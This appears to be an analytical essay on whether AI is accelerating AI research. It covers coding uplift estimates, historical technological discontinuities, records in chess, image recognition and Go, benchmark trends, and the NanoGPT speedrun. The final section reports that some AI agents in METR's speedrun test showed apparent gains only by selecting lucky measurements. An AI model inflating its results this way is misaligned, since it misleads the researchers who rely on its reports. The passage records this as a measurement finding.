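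The assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding is only a rough median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The same rule gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. The uplift exceeds two only if the share was more than a third. Kwa acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary the share. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate at one half rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

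The Cobb–Douglas rule also assumes a fixed degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa relaxes this assumption with a more general formula, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a parameter σ sets how easily one can replace the other. At low values of σ, more of one is of little use without more of the other, while at high values the two are nearly interchangeable. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code would imply at different values of σ.

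| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much code requires AI to make each hour of coding vastly more productive. That frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speedup per hour is enough. The effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure by coincidence.

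If code and other work were perfect complements, sensible researchers would at most double their code output, however fast coding became. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that code and other work are not perfect complements, but it could equally mean that researchers are writing more code than is sensible.

AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. In another version of the model, the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, the eightfold rise implies speedups of 2.8 on high-stakes code and 22.6 on low-stakes code, and a researcher uplift of 2.49. Varying the low-stakes share between 30% and 90% gives uplifts from 2.33 to 2.66.

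All these versions assume that a line of new code is equal to an old line of the same kind, which is the weakest part of the argument. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines for a task when they could use AI, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. Correcting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's last model then gives an uplift of only 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa replies that wordiness can't account for most of the recent growth, because output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and has more than tripled since.

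New code may also do things that barely matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a rework of a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Researchers may also spend too long building things with AI because they enjoy it. Kwa finds each of these objections plausible but thinks they are unlikely to bring uplift below 2. He estimates it at about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

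Together, the objections are stronger than Kwa's one-by-one treatment suggests. If coding used to take half of working time, the Cobb–Douglas rule requires more than four times as much code of the old quality for an uplift above two. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, and half of what remains after correcting for length adds nothing, useful output has risen to only 2.2 times its old level, which gives an uplift of about 1.5. Anthropic could narrow the range by checking samples of its code for length and usefulness, which outsiders can't do.

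### From faster coding to faster AI progress

Writing code quickly is only the first step towards better models, and some of the gain can be lost at each later step, starting with code review. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis of 28 million automated build-and-test runs by CircleCI, which sells such services. Activity rose by 59%, but the amount of work reaching the main version of the product fell by 7% for the median team. These were ordinary software teams, and Anthropic's figure counts only merged code. Still, Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck there too.

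Researchers must then decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked its models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Such help would save researchers some wasted effort without replacing their best decisions.

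Experiments also need compute, which AI tools do not supply. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of R&D is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes R&D 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of R&D takes an uplift of about 3.5. Cotra's square-root rule would give a slightly smaller speedup.

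Finally, software accounts for only part of the growth in effective compute. If it supplies half of that growth and training compute stays on its previous trend, software progress that is 1.77 times as fast makes effective compute grow only 1.39 times as fast. The table traces the eightfold rise through each step of the calculation, using the Cobb–Douglas rule with half of time spent on coding, Greenblatt's exponents and an equal split between software and training compute.

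| Factor of increase | New code as useful as old | AI code 1.83 times as long | Also, half of the rest adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful code per person | 8 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Researchers' speed | 2.83 | 2.09 | 1.48 |
| Software progress | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Growth of effective compute | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

The chain explains how Anthropic could report eight times as much code and also say, in April 2026, that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a doubling. In its August risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster but still not twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company was also less sure of this than before, because its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. That autumn, METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was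 roughly twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Uplift also leaves out acceleration from other causes. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which under Greenblatt's rule would multiply research input by about 1.6 a year even if AI tools never improved. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, AI R&D would be about five times as fast, with AI tools accounting for a factor of two. A company that watched only for a doubling due to AI would not reach its threshold until its research was about five times as fast as before.

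## How to define and measure a discontinuity

Outsiders looking for a jump in a benchmark's records need a rule for predicting new records from earlier ones. The most detailed rule comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. AI Impacts applied the rule to ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies to learn how often and in what circumstances progress jumps.

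### From a new record to a number of years

The first step is to choose a metric. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, as its running example. A new gin might greatly increase the cotton cleaned per worker per day without making cleaning much cheaper, so the same machine can be a jump on one metric and ordinary progress on another. The researchers looked for metrics that were of natural interest and had data they could find. They excluded metrics that would show a jump for trivial reasons, such as seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household found a cheap supplier.

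Next they assembled the record history. If a source gave a record as between 10 and 12, they used 10. They tested a new record only if it had at least two predecessors, because a single point gives no trend.

The third step is to estimate the past rate of progress. For each new record, a researcher judged whether the earlier ones had been growing linearly, by the same amount each year, or exponentially, by the same percentage. The rate is the average between the first and last records of the chosen period, and not a line of best fit. The researchers then worked out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented, and subtracted the years that had actually passed:

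years ahead = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed

Suppose a record stands at 50 and has been rising by 2 points a year. A year later, a result of 62 appears. The trend predicted 52, so the excess is 10 points, or five years. The formula gives the same answer, since 12 points are six years of progress and one year has passed. If past growth is read as 4% a year, the calculation uses logarithms:

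years ahead = ln(62 ÷ 50) ÷ ln(1.04) − 1 ≈ 4.5

The two readings nearly agree because 62 is not far above 50. If the result of 62 had taken six years to arrive, it would have fallen exactly on the linear trend. A long standstill followed by a sudden catch-up therefore does not count as a discontinuity.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it equals at least a hundred years of past progress, and moderate if it equals between ten and a hundred. The result of 62 would be too small to count as either. A discontinuity is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. Researchers judge robustness without a formula, and their judgement matters most where data are sparse. The series for book production, for example, has one point every fifty or hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the best guess is not very surprising.

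Measuring jumps in years of progress lets us compare very different technologies, but it also makes the threshold much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. A result ten years ahead of the trend is about 10% above the trend value if the record grows by 1% a year, but about a thousand times that value if the record doubles every year.

### Ten events worth more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises results for 38 trends, although its opening paragraph gives the number as 37. Ten events caused a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend.

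| Event | Date | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
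| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

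Another five events caused moderate robust discontinuities: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, some metal pellets shot into space in 1957 and the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend in some metric, but the earlier records were too unclear for this to be remarkable. Grace judged robustness herself. She expected further checking to correct many details, but would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three robust events.

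Of the trends, 32% had at least one large robust discontinuity, and 53% had a discontinuity of some kind. Only 1.4% of individual records were large robust discontinuities. On average, these accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, so most progress came in smaller steps, even in fields the researchers had picked for their apparent jumps. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of more than ten years.

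Several of the ten depend on a narrow choice of metric. The first telegraph cable needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they released more for their cost. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), an essay by Korzekwa, another member of the group, objects that anyone who can choose the metric and the period can make any invention look smooth. They could also make almost any invention look like a jump. The best protection is to choose the metric for its importance before looking at the data, but the researchers could only partly do this because they needed metrics with records.

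### Ship size and the choice of trend

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the assumed past trend, which is hardest to choose for ships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) lists the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest battleships from 1637 to 1876. Tonnage was then an estimate of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width. If growth was linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards, the series contains eleven discontinuities of more than ten years. The largest is HMS *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two iron-hulled, armour-plated warships, which was 77 years ahead of the trend. A second series, for the ships' weight, contains six discontinuities.

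All of these discontinuities disappear if the trend is a hyperbola, a curve that grows at an ever-higher percentage rate and reaches infinity on a particular date. The group noticed that 1 ÷ tonnage³ had fallen in nearly a straight line for more than two centuries. If that line is extended, no ship is more than nine years ahead of it.

The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship, was about six times as large as any other ship afloat. AI Impacts had no long record of civilian ship sizes, so it used the record for navy ships, the largest of which had been nearly as large as the largest civilian ship three years earlier. The table shows how far ahead the *Great Eastern* was under five assumptions. The figures of 416 and 11 are AI Impacts' own, and the others come from applying the same method to the same tonnage data.

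| Assumed trend in ship size before 1858 | Years ahead |
|---|---|
| Linear growth at the average rate since 1637 | About 1,790 |
| Exponential growth at the average rate since 1637 | 416 |
| Exponential growth at the average rate since 1804 | About 210 |
| Hyperbola in which 1 ÷ tonnage falls in a straight line | About 115 |
| Hyperbola in which 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line | 11 |

The last figure is misleadingly small because the hyperbolic curve predicted ships of unlimited size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early, whatever its size. Any jump measured in years against a hyperbola must be small near the curve's final date. The curve also turned out to be wrong, since no one built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. But constant percentage growth fits the earlier data poorly, because they had been accelerating for two hundred years.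 An observer in 1855 would have had some reason to expect either trend. Grace judged both the *Great Eastern* and the *Warrior* to be robust discontinuities, so even the label "robust discontinuity" presupposes a linear or exponential trend.

The researchers assumed a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly showed something else. This rule is reasonable because someone who keeps trying formulas will eventually find one that fits any history, including its jumps. But where progress really is accelerating, the rule will produce discontinuities that a better curve would have predicted.

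Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity also depends on the scale of measurement. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere studied the fastest journeys around the world. Yuri Gagarin cut the record from almost 33 hours to 108 minutes in 1961, on the first human spaceflight. His flight was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts as equal progress. Both calculations are correct, but the flight counts as a discontinuity only on the second scale.

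Sempere also measured the *Great Eastern* by how long it remained the longest passenger ship, which was 41 years. This measure needs no assumption about the past trend, but nobody can calculate it until someone breaks the record. It also depends on how hard people try to beat the record, which may stand for decades either because it was far ahead of its time or because people lost interest in beating it.

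For the most extreme events, these choices affect the measured size of the discontinuity but not whether there was one. Explosive power per unit weight rose about fourfold over a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons exceeded the best earlier explosives by a factor of more than 2,000. AI Impacts puts these weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, assuming exponential growth, while a linear trend would put them roughly three million years ahead. A lead of ten or twenty years could much more easily disappear under a different trend, so a careful analyst would calculate it under several plausible trends and report the range.

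### Selection and Sempere's base rate

A third of the trends had a large robust jump, but this share can't be applied to all technologies because the researchers went looking for jumps. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora and searched for images of abrupt graphs. They also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They gathered about ninety suggestions and investigated those that looked promising and had usable data. AI Impacts says that its cases are probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities, and treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. This bound is imperfect because the group examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times.

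Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and so estimated that roughly one technology in ten has a large robust discontinuity at some point.

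To turn this into a yearly probability, he measured the time before each technology with a big discontinuity had its first one, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, leaving out printing, whose jump came in 1450. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will have a big jump, and about 0.1% a year for one about which nothing is known. The individual times ranged from 13 to 163 years, so the average is a poor predictor of any one case.

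The list is a clear improvement on a collection of suspected jumps, but it isn't a random sample. A technology generally has to succeed to get a history page on Wikipedia, and successful technologies may have had more jumps than those that faded. Sempere also had no numerical series for most of his cases. He warned that someone interested in discontinuities, as he was, might see too many of them.

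He also used the word more loosely than AI Impacts does. He counted radar because state funding made wartime progress so fast, although that progress came through several versions, each better than the last. That could be an acceleration without any single large jump. His 24% is therefore closer to the share of technologies with a burst of very rapid progress.

AI Impacts had examined eight of the same technologies. In a reply to Sempere, a contributor to its investigation pointed out that Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, and that AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. This roughly matches Sempere's guess of a third, but eight cases are too few to confirm it. The contributor also raised the problem of how finely to divide technology. Robotics contains many more inventions than condoms do, so it has more chances to include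 a discontinuity. Splitting broad fields into narrow ones therefore gives a lower rate of discontinuities from the same history.

Another commenter on Sempere's essay thinks the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is of little use, because a researcher with enough hindsight and archival material can make nearly any development look continuous. The commenter would ask instead whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them. European ships improved over centuries, but the Aztecs had not been able to see those improvements. Sempere replied that he had not used hindsight to explain jumps away, and that if he had, the true rate of discontinuities would be even higher than his estimate. His reply defends the estimate, but the commenter's point about observers still stands, because a record history describes how progress looked to someone who could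 see every record as it was set.

### Where the jumps came from

Some of the ten large events followed a sudden rise in spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. In the discussion of Sempere's essay, one participant argues that such jumps belong in a separate category, because outsiders can estimate how likely a sudden rise in spending is. He considers a secret AI project costing $1 trillion when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. Even with ten thousand times the spending, the project would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend, because the computing power used for AI was already growing so quickly.

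Other discontinuities happened because someone wanted an extreme result that had little practical value. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy in exchange for range. Grace suggests engineers could have sent a shell as high as the Paris Gun did for some time before anyone had a reason to. Korzekwa thinks many records for ships and buildings happened when someone with enough money wanted to build something big and the methods already existed.

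Jumps may therefore be more common in metrics that few people are trying to improve. Grace left the question open, but her colleagues' classification of the trends is relevant to it. They separated features, which are desirable but not a technology's main purpose, from measures of performance, which come close to that purpose. The height of a building is a feature, while the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is a measure of performance.

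| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as the intensity of a light source | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The pattern makes sense because when many people compete to improve the same thing, someone will usually make each small improvement as soon as it becomes possible, so newcomers have few chances to make a large one. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. About half of the 73 discontinuities in product features come from six trends, two for warship size and four overlapping ones for structure height. The warship discontinuities depend on the assumed curve, and a single tall building can count in all four height trends.

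Some of the jumps in travel records happened because a new technology had to pass a threshold before it could compete. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had had enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no aeroplane could cross without stopping until 1919, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the transatlantic record all at once, and the first aeroplane to make the crossing was about four times as fast as a liner.

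Intercontinental missiles are a purer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first to do so was certain to be far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. A sudden change in a broad record can thus come from a narrower trend that had been rising steadily without affecting that record.

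New science played a part in at least two of the ten events. Nuclear weapons relied on fission, which had recently been discovered. Physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until a new family of ceramics superconducted at more than 90. But important discoveries do not always produce jumps. Penicillin did not cause one in American deaths from syphilis, partly because earlier treatments were already improving fast. Korzekwa often found that lesser-known progress just before a famous invention accounted for most of the apparent discontinuity.

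Discontinuities also tended to occur when the pace of progress changed. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. She concluded that a discontinuity may signal faster progress to come, but called this a quick observation that needed checking.

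The method may account for part of this association. The researchers did not adopt a new, faster trend until its third record, so they compared the first two with the old, slower one. Suppose progress speeds up from 2 points a year to a steady 20, and the next record comes two years later. That record is 40 points higher, which would have taken 20 years at the old rate, so it counts as an 18-year discontinuity even though there was no sudden jump. Gaps between records make such mistakes more likely, because a short burst and a lasting acceleration can both lead to the same next record, and only later records can show which one occurred.

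## Records on single tasks

Chess has one of the longest regular records in AI. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and lists their ratings in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the list's top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. That rating rose almost in a straight line, even around 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. No program on the list was ten or more years ahead of the trend.

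The largest departure from the line came in 2008, when the top rating was four years ahead. That year the association began running some programs on a much faster computer, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists whose hardware had not changed also jumped, so better software must explain part of the gain. The Swedish list jumped further than the others by roughly the 120 points that its average program gained, and the faster computer probably explains that difference.

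Hardware and software are usually harder to separate. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. Computing power alone accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. It grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained in an average year.

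But algorithms improved over the same decades, and this kind of comparison tends to credit computing power with the effects of anything else that grew alongside it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, gained about 675 points on fixed hardware between 2013 and 2026, or about 50 points a year from software alone. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but software has clearly contributed more than the remaining 12% suggests.

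### AlexNet and AlphaGo

The neural network AlexNet was a famous advance in image recognition, but there was hardly any earlier record to compare it with. The yearly ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, began in 2010. Every entry that year and the next mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this three years ahead of the trend if progress is measured by the error rate, four years if by its logarithm and six if by its reciprocal. None of these reaches ten years, but two earlier competitions are too few to establish a trend.

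The ten-year threshold was also nearly impossible to meet. Error rates had been falling by a little over two percentage points a year, so on the simplest scale even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead. AlexNet's modest lead is therefore a poor measure of its importance, which came from showing researchers how well neural networks could perform.

The Go programs of 2016 and 2017 are harder to judge because their developer, Google DeepMind, used far more computing power and staff than earlier teams. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. According to a request that Sempere quotes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts considered Go a particularly important case to test, with Elo ratings adjusted for hardware. Yet Go is not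 among the trends in the group's published results.

Just before the match with Lee, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo was less of a jump than it seemed. Its largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, and he was off by one year. Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the reported trend, but saw no clear evidence that it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

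The share of AlphaGo's gain that came from extra chips depends on how much those chips would have helped older programs. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200 in its weakest configuration to well over 3,000 in its strongest. Thompson and colleagues associate a tenfold increase in computing power with a gain of 246 points in Go. At that rate, 40 times the processors and 280 times the graphics chips would add roughly 400 to 600 points, which leaves at least 200 unexplained. AlphaGo may have gained more from extra hardware than its predecessors would have, which would itself be an advance in software. Running Crazy Stone or Zen on a similar cluster would have tested this, as Brundage suggested.

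Hardware explains less of the progress in 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the original AlphaGo 100–0 after three days of training and with less computing power, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* reports that a later version won 89 of 100 games against the program that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. The three days of training still took considerable computing, because the program played millions of games against itself.

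The 2016 result was probably due largely to a jump in investment. The case for a jump in software is stronger for 2017, although it is uncertain how many years of progress that jump represented. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, asks whether there would have been a discontinuity if strong Go programs had been commercially valuable. There might not have been, since jumps seem to be rarer where many people compete to improve the same thing, as they now do in AI.

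### Thousands of short records

Famous cases can't show how often benchmark records jump. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used a much broader sample of 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with data from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results.

Many of these benchmarks had too short a history to show a trend. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from at least three dates. To compare the shapes of the records, the researchers required five or more successive records over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks used several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves. The researchers rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 and sorted the curves into three groups with a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar items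 close together.

| Pattern | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 22% with late bursts is not an estimate of how often large discontinuities occur, because rescaling removes the size of the gains. A benchmark with records of 90.0, 90.1, 90.2 and 91.0 has the same shape as one with records of 10, 18, 26 and 90. Flat stretches can also occur because scores have reached their ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. In the last case, a burst may only mean that someone returned to the benchmark with newer methods.

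Missing results can also create apparent bursts, because steady progress looks like a standstill followed by a jump when the records in between are absent. To see how complete Papers with Code was, Ott and colleagues chose 20 datasets and sampled 365 of the papers that cited them. Fourteen contained results that were records when they appeared, which implies about 291 such papers across the 20 datasets. Papers with Code had 95 of these, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths.

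Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is rather unpredictable and prone to sudden bursts. This is a fair description of single benchmarks, but the data cannot show how many of the bursts were sudden gains in ability. Bursts that affected many benchmarks at once are the most likely to have been such gains. Large relative gains in language processing clustered somewhat around 2018 and 2019, which the researchers tentatively attribute to a real improvement in language models. Combining benchmarks into one index makes these shared bursts easier to see.

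### A model of shrinking improvements

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, tried to predict how large the next record would be. They explain in a footnote that they would ideally have used data about AI development itself, but that such data is difficult to access. Benchmark histories were a poor substitute because even the longest one in their data had only 14 results. They therefore started with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and chose 25 categories with 1,731 world records in total.

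Improvements shrank in a regular way as records accumulated. In the model, the size of the improvement that follows record number *t* is

improvement = A × t^β × random factor

For speedruns, the improvement is the logarithm of the ratio of the old time to the new one. For benchmarks, it is the fall in the log odds of an error, ln(e ÷ (1 − e)), where e is the error rate. On this scale, cutting errors from 50% to 33% counts about as much as cutting them from 2% to 1%, since both roughly halve the odds of an error.

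The exponent β sets how fast the improvements shrink. It averaged about −0.93 for speedruns, so a typical fourth improvement was a little over a quarter the size of the first. For machine learning benchmarks it averaged about −0.57, which makes the fourth improvement just under half the size of the first. A typical first improvement on a benchmark would reduce an error rate of 20% to about 17%. Both A and β differ between categories, but the model assumes they come from a shared distribution. Estimates for a benchmark with only four results can therefore use information from hundreds of others.

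Erdil and Sevilla tested the model on improvements they had not used to fit it. For speedruns, they fitted it to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of each later improvement. For machine learning, they held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. They compared the model's predictions with a forecast that the record would not change.

| What they predicted | Average error if one predicts no change | Average error of the model |
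|---|---|---|
| Later speedrun improvements | 0.77% | 0.59% |
| Last improvement on a benchmark | 16.9% | 10.6% |

The model beat a forecast of no change in both tests, but every test case was an improvement, so that forecast was bound to be wrong. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well on the benchmarks, with an error of 10.8%, so the data show that improvements shrink but not by what formula. The benchmark test covered only the size of the next record, not its date. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla added a separate model of timing and forecast the record eight weeks ahead. This reduced the error from 3.99% to 3.17% on a measure that gives more weight to large misses.

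Large jumps remain possible because the random factor varies widely. The upper end of the range that should contain 95% of improvements is about 54 times the lower end. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that an improvement roughly ten times the recent size comes about once in every fifty records. Most benchmarks never have that many records and so would never show such a jump. But the dataset contains 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, and at that rate about thirty of the improvements would be this large. Anyone who searches hundreds of benchmarks for a large jump will probably find one, even if nothing unusual is happening in AI.

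The timing of records shows that attempts became more frequent or better as the records advanced. If people had made attempts at a constant rate, and each attempt had the same chance of reaching a given result, every record would have been harder to beat than the last, and the gaps between records would have grown about 2.7-fold each time. The actual gaps stayed constant or grew slowly.

A few of the speedruns switched abruptly from slow progress to a lasting faster pace. Erdil and Sevilla left these trend breaks out of the model because there were too few to study. This is a serious omission for the study of takeoff, since a lasting rise in the pace is what we would expect if AI began speeding up AI research. The model can estimate how often a single record will be surprisingly large, but not how likely a lasting acceleration is.

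### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model in the shortest time, provides one of the few public records of work that resembles AI development. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 124 million parameters until it reaches a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text. They publish their code, so each can build on the last record.

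In April, METR (2026) analysed the 77 NanoGPT speedrun records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. The contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, but at a very uneven pace. The time fell to about three minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July. It then fell by 20% in three months, to 2.33 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it had fallen by nearly 40% more.

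Most of the rapid progress in 2024 came from applying existing techniques. METR, with Claude's help, classified each record by where its idea came from and how original it was. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, the Muon optimiser, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The others mainly applied published techniques. A third of the later records introduced new ideas. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques multiplied that speed by a further 3.0, and inventions by a further 1.6. The 15-fold speedup of the first eight months is therefore a poor measure of the pace of AI research.

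Simple changes also produced most of the speedup. Those that METR rated shallow or moderate account for a 21-fold speedup, so the deeper ideas contributed only a further factor of about 1.5. One contributor made training 30% faster by switching to a newly released software library. But the speedrun may understate the value of deep ideas, because some are far more useful elsewhere. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

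The official history credits four of the 77 records to AI agents, each working with a human partner. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. The four are not clearly different from recent human contributions. METR does not know how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed them.

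A controlled test shows more clearly what agents can do alone. In July, METR (2026) started agents from record 78 and gave them access to H100 chips for experiments. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement, with the agent achieving more on smaller budgets and the researchers more on larger ones. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

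The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the human rate, spending $3,000 yields a speedup of only 1.2%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it reran their final code. They had only been selecting lucky measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, but these were small compared with what people had already achieved. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would lower the cost but probably not raise the largest speedup the agents reached. The test also leaves out people working with agents, which is how most AI research now happens.

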